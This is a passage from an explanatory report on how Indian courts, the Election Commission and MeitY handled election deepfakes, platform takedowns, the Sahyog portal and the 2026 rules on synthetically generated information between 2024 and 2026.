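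The judges heard the case the next day, 2 May, and declined to make rules themselves. "At the 11th hour, courts cannot interfere," they said, according to Outlook India's *HC Directs Lawyers Organisation To Give Representation To ECI* (2024). They said they trusted the Commission as a constitutional body, let the lawyers put their case to it that day, and gave it until 6 May to decide. They also suggested, without ordering it, publishing the names of accounts that repeatedly post fake videos, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court "trusts ECI to act" on deepfake videos*.

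Six weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had intervened just before the election by suspending the government's fact-check unit. The two decisions are consistent, because suspending a new power leaves the existing rules in place, while the Delhi judges would have had to write new rules between polling days. The judges' complaint that this work should have been done before the election was fair, but it applied more to the Commission than to the petitioners, because the Commission had had the digital rights groups' letter since March.

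### The direction of 6 May

The Commission met the court's deadline by writing to every recognised national and state party on the evening of 6 May. The letter, which included duties on synthetic media, came 17 days after voting began, seven days after the BJP delegation and four days after the court hearing. Two of the seven phases were over and the third was due the next morning. The Commission summarised the letter in a press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), and TaxGuru (2024), a legal information site, reposted the full letter.

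1. Parties must not spread information that is "patently false, untrue or misleading", or impersonate anyone. This includes synthetic or modified material that looks authentic and deceives people.
2. They must not let their social media accounts publish deepfakes that break existing rules.
3. When a deepfake comes to a party's notice, the party must take the post down at once, and within three hours at most.
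4. The party must also identify the person responsible within its ranks and warn them.
5. It must report unlawful content, and fake accounts that resemble its own, to the platform. If the platform leaves them up, the party should go to a Grievance Appellate Committee.

The letter also told parties not to demean women, use children in campaigning or show harm to animals. BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* noted that the letter did not ban AI. It did not require labels either, so parties could keep sending voters authorised likenesses without labelling them.

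The three-hour limit was much shorter than the 24, 36 or 72 hours that platforms had under the IT Rules, but it applied only to recognised parties. It put no new duties on platforms, anonymous accounts, independent candidates, small unrecognised parties or the firms that made the clips. The BJP had asked for tighter control of platforms, and the digital rights groups had asked for much the same, but the Commission instead regulated the parties, over which the Model Code gave it some authority. By April 2026 it was telling platforms themselves to act within three hours, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026).

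Even within the parties the limit was easy to avoid. After Reetom Singh's arrest, a Congress spokesperson in Assam suggested that he must have shared the Shah video "in his personal capacity". The letter covers parties' own accounts and, more vaguely, their representatives, but does not settle whether a party worker's personal account counts. The Chandigarh Youth Congress's post of the cloned Aamir Khan was clearly within the rule. Sujata Paul's post of the cloned Ranveer Singh was a harder case because she was a spokesperson using her own account. The rule did not cover the Facebook page that paid to promote fake opinion polls in Delhi later in May, unless someone could show that a party ran the page.

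It was also unclear when the three hours began, because the Commission did not specify who had to notify a party or how anyone would record the time. The press note and the letter differ on what the limit covered. Under the press note, parties had to remove "any such content" within three hours, which includes misinformation of every kind. In the letter, the limit applies to "deepfake audios/videos". The Shah clip, which was edited from his genuine words, falls under the press note but perhaps not under the letter, although that clip had prompted the BJP to approach the Commission.

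The letter listed existing offences, several with prison terms of up to two or three years, but set no penalty for missing the three-hour limit. The only consequence it required was a warning from the party to its worker. The Commission could still have used its general powers to issue notices or, in theory, suspend a party's recognition. *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a set of training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, later listed the direction as an "advisory".

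The last step, an appeal to the committee, was too slow to affect the election. Even if a party had appealed on the day the letter went out, the committee's 30-day target would have fallen on 5 June, the day after officials counted the votes.

It is hard to tell whether any party acted on the Commission's 6 May direction, because the Commission did not ask parties to report what they removed or when. The four best-known clips, of Shah, Gandhi, Khan and Singh, had led to removals and criminal complaints before that date, PTI reported. The Commission blamed forwarding and resharing for the "dangerously unrestrained" scale of misinformation, but its three-hour limit for removal covered only a party's own posts.

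### What the companies promised and removed

Technology companies made their main promise before the campaign, in February 2024, when 20 of them signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference. The accord is a voluntary agreement to develop tools against deceptive AI content aimed at voters, and it has no penalties. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, X, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the image-generation company Stability AI.

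Meta explained its rules in a letter to Ekō, a corporate accountability group that was testing them. Advertisers on political or social issues had to confirm their identity and name who was paying. They also had to disclose realistic AI-made or altered content that showed a real person saying or doing something they had not, or a person or event that did not exist. Fact-checkers could mark a post as "Altered", and Meta would then show it to fewer people. The Election Commission had a priority channel for reporting content, and Meta removed any advertisements the Commission flagged during the silent period before each polling day. The rules depended heavily on advertisers to disclose their use of AI and on the Commission to spot illegal advertisements.

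On 30 May, two days before the last polling day, OpenAI, whose representatives had met the Commission in February, disclosed that it had banned accounts run by STOIC, a political marketing firm in Israel. In May the accounts had begun generating comments that criticised the BJP and praised Congress. OpenAI stopped this activity less than 24 hours after it began, and found no sign that its tools had meaningfully widened the audience of STOIC or of the other influence operations it described. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, complained that the company should have disclosed the activity earlier. The operation produced written comments, so a rule on deepfakes would not have covered it.

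ElevenLabs' bans were arguably more relevant to the campaign, since cloned voices made up most of the AI content that fact-checkers found. In both cases, the company that made the tool could act on an account without an official order.

### Testing the advertising filters

Two groups of researchers tested how well platforms enforced their rules by submitting advertisements that broke them. Platforms review advertisements before showing them, so the researchers could learn whether each one was approved and withdraw it before any voter saw it.

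| | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Access Now and Global Witness | Ekō and India Civil Watch International |
| Dates in 2024 | February and March, before voting | 8 to 13 May, during voting |
| Submitted | 48 | 22 |
| Approved | 48 | 14 |
| Rejected | None | 5 for hate speech or incitement, 3 as possible political advertisements |
| Use of AI | None | An AI-generated image in each |

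For the YouTube test, the researchers wrote 16 short false messages in English, translated them into Hindi and Telugu, and made each into a video of black text on a coloured background. According to Access Now and Global Witness' *Votes will not be counted* (2024), one message said the voting age had risen to 21, and another said women could vote by text message. A third urged people to turn up "in force" at the polling stations of a religious group. YouTube's policy prohibits all of these and lists telling people to vote by text as an example.

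The 48 approvals came from 16 messages, so they are not 48 independent results. But a filter that approved four out of five messages like these would approve all 16 less than 3% of the time, so YouTube's first check was stopping few of them, if any. The test does not measure how YouTube handles deepfakes, which are harder to recognise than false statements in plain text.

Google replied that none of the advertisements had run and that its enforcement had several layers. It said that passing "an initial technical check" did not mean an advertisement would stay up, and that the researchers had deleted theirs before the remaining reviews. The researchers answered that they had waited until YouTube approved the advertisements for publication, and that an advertiser in a fast campaign could have them running within hours. Google's point is partly fair, because the test cannot show how long such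 an advertisement would have stayed up, but voters would already have seen a false voting age before any later review began.

Ekō's test dealt more directly with synthetic media. Its researchers made advertisements by combining hateful and false claims already circulating in India with images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E, including pictures of places of worship on fire and a person burning a voting machine. They submitted the advertisements in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada from new Facebook accounts outside India. Meta approved 14 within 24 hours, according to Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated* (2024). Some called for burning Muslims, one for executing an opposition leader, and one echoed the doctored Shah speech. Meta labelled none of them as AI-generated.

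Stability AI and OpenAI, which made two of the three image tools, had signed the Munich accord, as had the platform's owner. The researchers could also get a rejected advertisement approved in under 12 hours by changing a few words or generating a new image.

Meta's identity check stopped three advertisements that its content review had not rejected, because a dummy account abroad cannot complete the authorisation for political advertising. But the check worked only when Meta's system recognised an advertisement as political, and 14 got past it.

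Ekō scheduled the advertisements for the 48-hour silent period in districts that voted in the third and fourth phases. Third-phase voting ended on 7 May, so approvals from 8 May onwards could have fallen only in the fourth phase's silent period, which began on the evening of 11 May. Meta's systems did not block the advertisements for being scheduled in a silent period. Real campaigns also advertised during the silent period. Ekō cites a study by Lokniti-CSDS, a Delhi research programme, which found that the BJP had placed most of these advertisements and Congress many.

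Meta's public answer resembled Google's. A spokesperson told the trade publication Storyboard18 that Meta continued to review ads after they went live, and that it could not comment on these ads because the researchers had deleted them immediately (*Meta approved political ads inciting violence in India*). Ekō had good reason to delete them, since leaving them up would have shown voters calls for murder.

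YouTube has passed this kind of test elsewhere. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, it rejected every false election advertisement that Global Witness submitted in English and Spanish, and banned the group's channel. But it approved all the Portuguese ones before Brazil's election that year. In a British test later in 2024, YouTube and TikTok rejected all the advertisements or suspended the accounts, according to Global Witness' *TikTok and YouTube pass new test*. A shortage of reviewers who read Hindi or Telugu cannot fully explain the Indian result, because YouTube also approved the 16 English versions.

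## June 2024 to January 2026: labelling orders and the Sahyog takedown portal

The rules on synthetic media had not changed when Modi began his third term in June 2024, and Parliament passed no law on the subject over the next year and a half. Officials mostly changed how they used existing powers. MeitY kept issuing advisories, and the Election Commission began asking parties to label AI material as well as remove it. The Home Ministry opened Sahyog, an online portal through which officials across India send takedown notices to platforms.

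### The September 2024 advisory

A financial fraud prompted MeitY's next advisory. Advertisements on Meta's services showed deepfakes of Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of the National Stock Exchange, urging people to join WhatsApp groups for stock tips. Meta eventually removed the advertisements after the exchange complained, but the exchange told the Bombay High Court that the process was "extremely time-consuming and impracticable", according to Prateek Shukla's *MeitY urges swift removal of fake content by intermediaries after HC order* (2024). In an interim order, the court required Meta to remove such material within ten hours of a complaint from the exchange.

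MeitY cited that order when it wrote to intermediaries on 3 September 2024. It presented the letter as a continuation of its December 2023 and March 2024 advisories and described the 36-hour limit for official orders as a maximum, according to Khaitan & Co's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal Of Prohibited Content From Platforms* (2024). MeitY told platforms to remove content as soon as removal became necessary, without waiting for the time limits to expire, according to JSA's *Advisory by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology for intermediaries* (2024).

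This added almost nothing to the Rules, which already treated 36 hours as the maximum. The court's ten-hour limit mattered more because it was binding, though only on one platform and for one complainant.

### From removal to labels

During the general election the Election Commission told parties to take deepfakes down within three hours, but did not ask them to label AI material. It first asked for labels in January 2025, shortly before Delhi's assembly election, and repeated the instruction on 9 October, three days after it announced an election in the eastern state of Bihar. The Commission's *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025) told parties, leaders, candidates and "star campaigners" (well-known speakers whom parties register with the Commission) to mark synthetic content prominently with words such as "AI-Generated". It did not specify how large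 the label should be.

The Commission specified the label size on 24 October, 13 days before the first polling day. It said realistic synthetic clips of leaders delivering "electorally sensitive messages" were undermining fair competition, according to NDTV's *Poll Body Directs Parties To Declare AI-Generated, Synthetic Content*. The direction had five main terms.

1. **Label.** The label must cover at least 10% of the visible area, and on a video it must run along the top of the screen. In an audio clip it must take up the first 10% of the running time.
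2. **Maker.** The metadata or caption must name whoever generated the material.
3. **Consent.** Parties and candidates must not publish or forward unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, in a way likely to mislead voters.
4. **Removal.** A party must take misleading AI content off its official accounts within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report.
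5. **Records.** Parties must keep a file of all their AI campaign material, with the makers' details and timestamps, for the Commission to check on request.

*ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* (The Morung Express) quotes the terms on labels and consent. Joy (2025), in the Deccan Herald, and *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (Storyboard18) describe the record-keeping. MeitY had proposed the same 10% figure two days earlier in draft rules for platforms.

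The new terms corrected two weaknesses of the May 2024 direction. They separated the consent of the person shown from disclosure to the audience, and they gave the Commission records to inspect. But the parties kept those records, and the three-hour limit still covered only the parties' official accounts. The consent term also did not specify who could agree on behalf of a dead politician.

A 10% label works better in some formats than in others. In a one-minute call using a cloned voice, the notice would last six seconds. People usually hang up on automated calls sooner than that, though they would at least have heard that the voice was synthetic. A campaign cannot work out what 10% of a two-way call would be, because nobody knows the call's length in advance. A strip along the top of a video is conspicuous but easy to crop out.

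### The video of Modi's mother

Weeks before the October direction, a dispute in Bihar showed that a label does not protect a video if a court finds it insulting. On 10 September 2025 the state's Congress party posted a 36-second video on X in which Modi dreams that his late mother, Heeraben, criticises his politics. The party had labelled it "AI GENERATED", according to *Patna HC orders Congress to take down AI-generated video* (Mishra, 2025).

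The Delhi police opened a case on 13 September over alleged damage to the reputations of Modi and his mother. Two days later Vivekanand Singh, an advocate, petitioned the Patna High Court (Madhyamam, *Cong ordered by Patna HC to remove AI-generated video of PM Modi*). In the petition, he called the video a "defamatory publication" and argued that it broke the Representation of the People Act's limits on parties (The Pioneer, *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video*, 2025).

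On 17 September 2025, the Patna High Court ordered Congress to take down an AI video targeting Prime Minister Modi's mother, a week after it was posted. Scroll reported that the video had 7.1 million views by that morning. The court also told the other respondents to stop the video circulating, and sent notices to the Election Commission, Rahul Gandhi, Meta, Google, X and MeitY, among others. *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi's Mother* (Patna Press, 2025) reported that Bihar Congress had deleted its post.

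According to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi*, the judges held that, at first sight, a constitutional democracy could not tolerate a video "humiliating a sizeable class of persons". They based this on dignity and reputation, which Indian courts treat as part of the right to life, and their reasons had little to do with AI. The description is odd for a video about one woman, but the judges may have had mothers in general in mind. Framing the harm that way avoided the question of whether a dead person has any rights over her likeness.

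This was an interim order, and the judges listed the constitutional questions for further examination on 15 October. Even so, it shows that disclosure alone does not protect a video from removal. Daepp and colleagues would call the video a "deep roast", meaning hostile but obviously artificial. It would probably have met the Commission's later test on consent, because few viewers would mistake a labelled dream for real footage. Congress still had to take it down in the weeks before an election, on grounds that could apply to much political satire.

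### How a Sahyog notice works

A notice sent through Sahyog usually leaves no public record, unlike the Patna case, which left one with a petitioner, two named judges, written reasons and a date for the next hearing. The portal opened in October 2024, after the Delhi High Court noted the need to reduce delays in platforms' responses to official requests, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, the Home Ministry unit that complained about the Shah video, developed and runs the portal.

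The Wire (2026) obtained the unpublished manual for platforms and described the manual for government agencies in a second article (2026). Together, the manuals show how a notice proceeds.

1. An authorised officer logs in. The manual lists 40 such officers, from the Home Ministry unit, central ministries including defence, finance and rural development, and the state police forces.
2. The officer chooses the legal basis, which is section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act together with either rule 3(1)(d), on unlawful content, or rule 3(2)(b), on nudity and impersonation.
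3. The officer picks a platform from a menu, enters one web address or uploads a list, and selects one or more reasons why the content is unlawful. Supporting evidence is optional.
4. The notice goes straight to the platform, or through the telecommunications department if it is for an internet provider. The platform can remove the content, ask for more information, or explain why it cannot comply.
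5. The authorised officer decides whether the explanation is good enough. If not, the officer can repeat the request, and then demand that the platform justify its refusal.
6. A platform that has not responded after 36 hours receives the same demand. Twelve hours later, the officer can upload a first information report, the police document that opens a criminal case. Officials may also invoke rule 7, under which the platform loses safe harbour.

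The manuals do not include the person who posted the content among the portal's "stakeholders", and no step involves informing that person or asking for a response. They list "fake news" and misinformation as possible targets of notices, alongside child abuse material, fraud and drug sales. A month after the Bombay High Court struck down the government's fact-check clause, officials had a portal through which they could still request the removal of false content.

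Sahyog's form lists WhatsApp among its platforms but asks for a web address, so officials can presumably use it only against public WhatsApp channels, not against copies in private chats.

### Notices and blocking orders

Section 69A of the IT Act already gave the government a blocking power with more safeguards than section 79(3)(b) notices. MeitY tightened the rules for these notices on 22 October 2025, with effect from 15 November. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) explains that the ministry wanted senior officials to be accountable and notices to be precise.

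| | Section 69A blocking order | Section 79(3)(b) notice before 15 November 2025 | Section 79(3)(b) notice since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Central government | Any authorised central, state or police agency | Joint Secretary or above, or a Director where there is none; in the police, a specially authorised Deputy Inspector General or above |
| Grounds | National security, public order and a few others | Any unlawful act | Same, but the notice must state the law, the unlawful act and the exact address |
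| Check beforehand | Committee of officials | None | None |
| Hearing for the author | Yes, if officials can identify the author | None | None |
| Review afterwards | Separate committee, at least every two months | None | Monthly, by a Secretary of the government concerned |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to seven years in prison | Loss of safe harbour | Loss of safe harbour |

The change addressed a valid complaint that junior police officers could sign takedown notices, but it did not give the author a hearing. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected in Newslaundry (2025) that the reviewing Secretary belongs to the department that made the request. It cited orders from railway officials in February 2025 to remove reports and videos of a stampede at a Delhi railway station. Under the amended rule, the railways could still judge a complaint about footage of their own failure.

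It is also unclear how strictly officials follow the rule on rank. A journalist told Singh (2026, *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*) that police inspectors, who rank well below a Deputy Inspector General, had sent notices about his posts.

The safeguards in section 69A are weaker in practice than on paper. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the government issues blocking orders in secret, so users do not learn the reasons and cannot contest them. The Wire reported that in February 2026 the journalist Anna M.M. Vetticad learned from X of a section 69A order against one of her posts. The legal difference still matters, because an author who discovers a section 69A order can argue that officials skipped a required step, while the rules on notices contain no such step.

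### X Corp v Union of India

X refused to join Sahyog and challenged it in the Karnataka High Court on 5 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September, calling the portal "an instrument of public good".

The main dispute was over what section 79(3)(b) does. X argued that it only describes when a platform loses immunity and gives nobody the power to order a removal. X said officials could tell a platform that a post was unlawful, but needed a court order or section 69A to compel its removal. The government answered that safe harbour has always depended on removing unlawful content, that the law defines what is unlawful, and that the officers who send notices have statutory duties.

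The text gives the government some support, since it refers to a platform "being notified by the appropriate Government or its agency", words the Supreme Court kept in *Shreya Singhal* in 2015. But it is hard to treat a notice as mere information when refusing to comply can lead to a criminal case. Justice Patel of the Bombay High Court had rejected a similar claim about the fact-check unit.

The parties also disagreed about whether *Shreya Singhal* still applied. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued that the number of internet users had nearly quadrupled since 2015 and that the judgment had relied on *Reno v. ACLU*, a 1997 American case that American courts no longer followed. Nagaprasanna agreed that *Shreya Singhal* could not control the 2021 Rules, because it concerned the 2011 rules that they replaced. SFLC.in objects that only the rules have changed since 2015. This seems right, because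 the Supreme Court was interpreting section 79 itself, and a ministry cannot change a court's reading of a statute by rewriting the rules made under it.

Nagaprasanna held that the right to free speech under Article 19 protects only citizens, so an American company could not rely on it. DIGIPUB, an association of 92 Indian digital publishers, had applied to join the case to argue on behalf of citizens whose work is taken down without notice, but he rejected its application. The ruling therefore does little to address the free speech claims of those citizens, who have the strongest case. The government's own examples of unlawful content included posts "showing the Nation in a poor state", which is not a ground for restricting speech under Article 19(2).

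X appealed. It disputed the judge's suggestion that it meant to defy Indian law, telling the court that it had complied with 26,641 (91%) of the 29,118 government removal requests it received between January and June 2025, according to *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. A two-judge bench asked the government to respond, South First reported.

The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over X's appeal, DIGIPUB's appeal and two Bombay petitions, one of them by Kunal Kamra. It argued that the Karnataka and Bombay courts had read *Shreya Singhal* in contradictory ways, and it wanted the cases heard with its own appeal over the fact-check unit. The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*, a newsletter on technology law, points out that the two courts were considering different clauses, one on what users may not post and the other on how platforms must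 remove it. In *Union of India versus Digipub News India Foundation* (2026), the Supreme Court stayed all four cases on 22 July 2026 while it considered the request. Because of the stay, the Bombay court adjourned Kamra's petition indefinitely in September.

The stay halted the challenges but did not stop the notices, and the courts had not issued a final ruling by early December 2026. Other courts have meanwhile pushed for wider use of the portal. In a public interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court directed X to join Sahyog, and in August 2026 X asked it to modify that direction, according to Live Law's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October, in a separate child-safety case, the Supreme Court expressed hope that the portal would eventually do much more than it can now, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove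 child abuse material* (2026).

### How many notices

The government does not regularly publish takedown figures, so the counts come from information requests, journalists and a parliamentary panel, and they measure different things. Madhyamam (2025) and Dureja's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* repeat figures that The Indian Express obtained. Ghosh, of the same newspaper, reviewed the Home Ministry unit's notices to X, which it sends outside the portal. ThePrint's *No platform's ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026) gives the panel's total.

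| Period | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to late 2025 | Notices to X | 91, covering over 1,100 web addresses | Ghosh |
| October 2024 to 8 April 2025 | Sahyog notices, not counting X | 130 | Madhyamam |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Sahyog orders to 19 platforms | 2,312 | Dureja |
| Launch to March 2026 | Web addresses sent to platforms | Over 141,000 | ThePrint |
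| March to July 2026 | Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, mostly through Sahyog | About 195,000 | Dureja |

One order can cover hundreds of posts, so the rows that count orders can't be compared with those that count web addresses. The two counts of orders in Dureja's article suggest a rise from about six a day to about 1,275. Different counting methods may explain some of that rise, but Meta's figures also suggest a steep increase. Meta reported taking down just over 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, or about 7,000 a month. Between March and July 2026, Instagram and Facebook received about 36,000 orders a month.

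The takedown window fell to three hours in February 2026, and Meta connected its systems to Sahyog so that content flagged there comes down without a separate human review. If a platform's staff don't look at a notice, only the officer who sent it has checked it. The monthly review is unlikely to catch many mistakes, because if 40 Secretaries shared the orders equally, each would have nearly 1,000 a month to review.

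Accounts differ on what the notices target. The government said in August 2026 that most of the content flagged over the previous two years involved cross-border financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children, according to Business Today (2026). Users and opposition politicians pointed to blocked posts about student protests, fuel policy and the West Bengal election. Both accounts could be true, since even a small share of 195,000 orders would be thousands, but nobody outside government can tell without a published breakdown.

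Nine of the 91 notices to X, covering 198 web addresses, cited the Representation of the People Act, according to Scroll. The largest went out on 13 May 2024, the fourth polling day of the general election, and listed 115 addresses over an allegedly doctored video. The Home Ministry was therefore already asking a platform to remove election videos in bulk while the Election Commission was writing to parties.

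The parliamentary panel found that no platform had ever lost safe harbour, despite delays in complying. X's 91% compliance rate suggests that the threat of losing it still works, although that figure includes requests made under other laws.

### Existing law or new rules

For most of this period, the government pointed Parliament to the tools it already had. Its written answer of 21 March 2025 listed the national portal for reporting cybercrime, the Home Ministry's coordination centre and Sahyog (Rajya Sabha, 2025). This list of what officials had set up is not evidence that the law was adequate.

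The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published on 5 November 2025, argued more directly against a separate AI law for the time being, because existing statutes could deal with many of the risks. For example, they said the IT Act and the criminal code could cover deepfake impersonation. They called for targeted amendments where the law had gaps, and for clarity on whether "intermediary" includes systems that generate content themselves. That uncertainty had undermined the government's complaint about Gemini in 2024.

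The guidelines are not binding, and their preference for existing law left room for amending the IT Rules. MeitY had opened its draft amendment on synthetic content for comment two weeks earlier. By August 2026 ministers were giving Parliament a different answer. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that the government had strengthened its framework against deepfakes by amending the Rules.

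## February to December 2026: binding rules on AI-generated content

MeitY published its amendment to the IT Rules in the official gazette on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February. The amendment introduced the legal term "synthetically generated information" (SGI) for realistic synthetic media and required companies to block some of it and label the rest. It also shortened the deadlines for removing all content, whether or not it was made with AI.

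Companies had ten days to prepare, which the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called "an aggressive timeline" in *Synthetic Information Related Amendments to Intermediary Guidelines* (2026). MeitY issued guidance on the day it published the rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published guidance*. The drafting also shows some haste. In two places MeitY had cited the code of criminal procedure but not the penal code, which defines the offences. It corrected this in its *Corrigenda* (2026) on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect.

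The three-hour takedown deadline was already binding by August, although two newspapers reported otherwise. The correction identifies the February amendment, which set the deadline, as a published notification, G.S.R. 120(E), and a notice that MeitY issued in March lists the same number among amendments already made. On 6 August, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that platforms were "now required" to act within three hours, IANS reported. That same day, the headline of The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described the deadline as a proposal. A day later, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026), in The Pioneer, said the deadline was still 36 hours. The newspapers may have confused the February amendment with a second one, which MeitY proposed in March and which was still a draft in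 August.

### What counts as SGI

Nanda (2026) quotes the definition of synthetically generated information (SGI) in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, an article for the intellectual property blog SpicyIP. Content is SGI if it meets four conditions.

1. It is audio, visual or audio-visual.
2. Someone used a computer to create or alter it "artificially or algorithmically".
3. It appears to be real, authentic or true.
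4. It shows a person or event in such a way that people would probably take it for an actual person or event.

The amendment then makes three exceptions, which SCC Online sets out clause by clause.

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, is not SGI if it leaves the meaning materially unchanged.
- Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research material is exempt unless it produces a false document or record.
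- Software that only improves accessibility, quality, translation or searchability is exempt if it does not generate or alter any material part of the original.

The definition does not mention AI. It depends on how a clip looks and whether someone altered it by computer, so it can cover a skilful edit as well as a deepfake. It gives the following results for the best-known items from 2023 and 2024.

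| Item | SGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aamir Khan's cloned voice over his 2014 promotional clip | Yes | Software made the voice, and the clip seems genuine |
| Amit Shah's speech, re-cut from his own words | Probably | The editor changed its meaning by computer |
| Karunanidhi's AI likeness at his party's conference | Yes | It is realistic, even though the party labelled it |
| Modi's speeches with AI voiceovers in other languages | Unclear | Translation is exempt, but a synthetic voice is new audio |
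| The lookalike whom people took for Modi dancing | No | Nobody needed to alter the footage |
| Gemini's answer about Modi | No | It was text |

A rule limited to AI would have missed the Shah clip. The definition still leaves out genuine footage with a false caption, which was far more common than AI content in the 2024 fact-checks. Such clips will carry no label, though they can break other parts of the IT Rules.

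*IT Act & Rules*, MeitY's list of questions and answers, makes the boundary of SGI less clear. It lists cropping as a routine edit that is not SGI, but the exception covers only edits that keep the meaning, and cropping can reverse the meaning of a speech. It also puts translations outside the definition and synthetic copies of a real person's voice inside it. A politician's speech translated and dubbed in his own cloned voice fits both categories. It would have been useful for MeitY to say which one applies, because parties use this kind of synthetic media more openly than any other.

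The definition does not cover text. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) notes that a chatbot's written answers, summaries or code probably do not count unless they amount to a false document. Prasada told the Lok Sabha that text was among the threats from deepfakes, but the rules he was describing do not require labels on text.

### Duties on companies whose tools make SGI

Rule 3(3) applies to an intermediary whose "computer resource" enables people to create or spread SGI. The intermediary must use reasonable technical measures, which may be automated, to stop users from making or sharing SGI that breaks any law. The rule names four kinds of content that intermediaries must block.

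- Child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and obscene or privacy-invading content.
- False documents and false electronic records. MeitY's examples are identity cards, certificates and official letters.
- Material about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition.
- False depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive people about who someone is, what they said or did, or whether the event took place.

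The last kind covers most election deepfakes, and MeitY's examples include fabricated recordings of election violence. Nanda objects that the threshold is too low, because a realistic clip that could deceive may break the rule without harming anyone, while Indian courts in celebrity deepfake cases usually look for some harm. His argument is weak for a cloned voice saying things a candidate never said, since misleading voters about what a candidate said is itself the harm. It is much stronger for parody, because a realistic sketch about a minister may deceive a few people who see it out of context, and the rule has no exception for satire.

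Other SGI is legal, but the company must mark it. The label on an image or video must be easy to notice, and an audio file must open with a spoken notice. The company must also embed permanent metadata or a similar record of origin, including a unique identifier for the tool that made or altered the file, as far as technically feasible. It must not let users remove either mark. MeitY interprets this as a ban on features such as "remove watermark" or "export without metadata".

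These duties revive the aims of the March 2024 advisories in a milder form. The advisories called for metadata that could identify a user who altered a file, whereas the amendment requires an identifier for the tool. The phrase "technically feasible" also allows for the fact that some marks will not survive.

The spoken notice is the most relevant requirement for campaign calls in a cloned voice. But it binds the company that supplies the voice, and a campaign could cut the notice from the start of the recording before making the calls. The party would then breach only the Election Commission's labelling direction.

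The amendment's test is whether the audience is likely to be deceived, and the consent of the person shown is relevant only for intimate images. A labelled clone of a dead politician endorsing one of two feuding children could therefore be lawful under Rule 3(3). A living politician who objects to a labelled clone can still complain of impersonation under a separate rule.

A company that offers such tools must warn users that misuse can lead to punishment under several laws, including the Representation of the People Act. It must also warn them that it may delete the content, close the account and, "in accordance with applicable law", give the user's identity to a victim who complains. Nanda considers the disclosure clause perhaps the most significant problem in the amendment, because no judge or official has to approve the disclosure and the complainant could use it to harass or expose someone.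 The reference to applicable law may provide some protection, but the rule does not specify which law. A minister who dislikes a satirical video could claim to be its victim and ask for the name of the person who made it.

It is also uncertain whether these duties reach the companies that matter most, those whose models generate the content. Intermediaries carry other people's content, but a voice-cloning company produces the audio itself from a few typed words, and a ministry cannot widen the Act's definition of an intermediary by rule. Nanda adds that the Act's idea of a "computer resource" suits programs with predictable output better than generative models. If a court decided that a voice-cloning company was the author of its model's output, Rule 3(3) would not apply to it, but it would also have no safe harbour and could face direct claims over that output.

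### What large platforms must check

The new Rule 4(1A) also requires significant social media intermediaries to ask users, before a post goes live, whether it is SGI. They must check the answer by technical means suited to the content and prominently label anything that the user has declared or the check has confirmed to be SGI. MeitY suggests a box reading "AI-generated: Yes/No".

A party posting its own leader's likeness has little reason to lie when asked to declare synthetically generated information (SGI). Someone who has cloned a rival's voice will tick "No", so labelling deepfakes depends on the platform's check. Suppose users upload 100,000 clips and declare none of them, 1,000 are SGI, and the detector classifies 99% of each kind correctly. That is better than the best commercial product managed on audio that circulated in 2024. The detector would catch 990 fakes but also put an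 AI label on 990 genuine recordings, so half the labels would be wrong. A politician who calls a real video a deepfake, as Dinesh Yadav did in 2024, could then sometimes cite the platform's label as support.

The Rules require "reasonable and proportionate" measures, so one missed clip should not count as a breach. A platform fails to exercise due diligence if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on SGI that breaks the Rules. According to Argus Partners' *Overview Of The IT Intermediary Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), it may then lose safe harbour for that content. This is a step towards the "automatic" loss that MeitY threatened in 2024, although a court would still have to decide what the platform knew.

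The amendment also tightened a rule that applies to content of all kinds. Since 2021, large platforms had been required only to "endeavour" to use automated tools against certain unlawful material. The amendment removed "endeavour", so they must now deploy appropriate technical measures.

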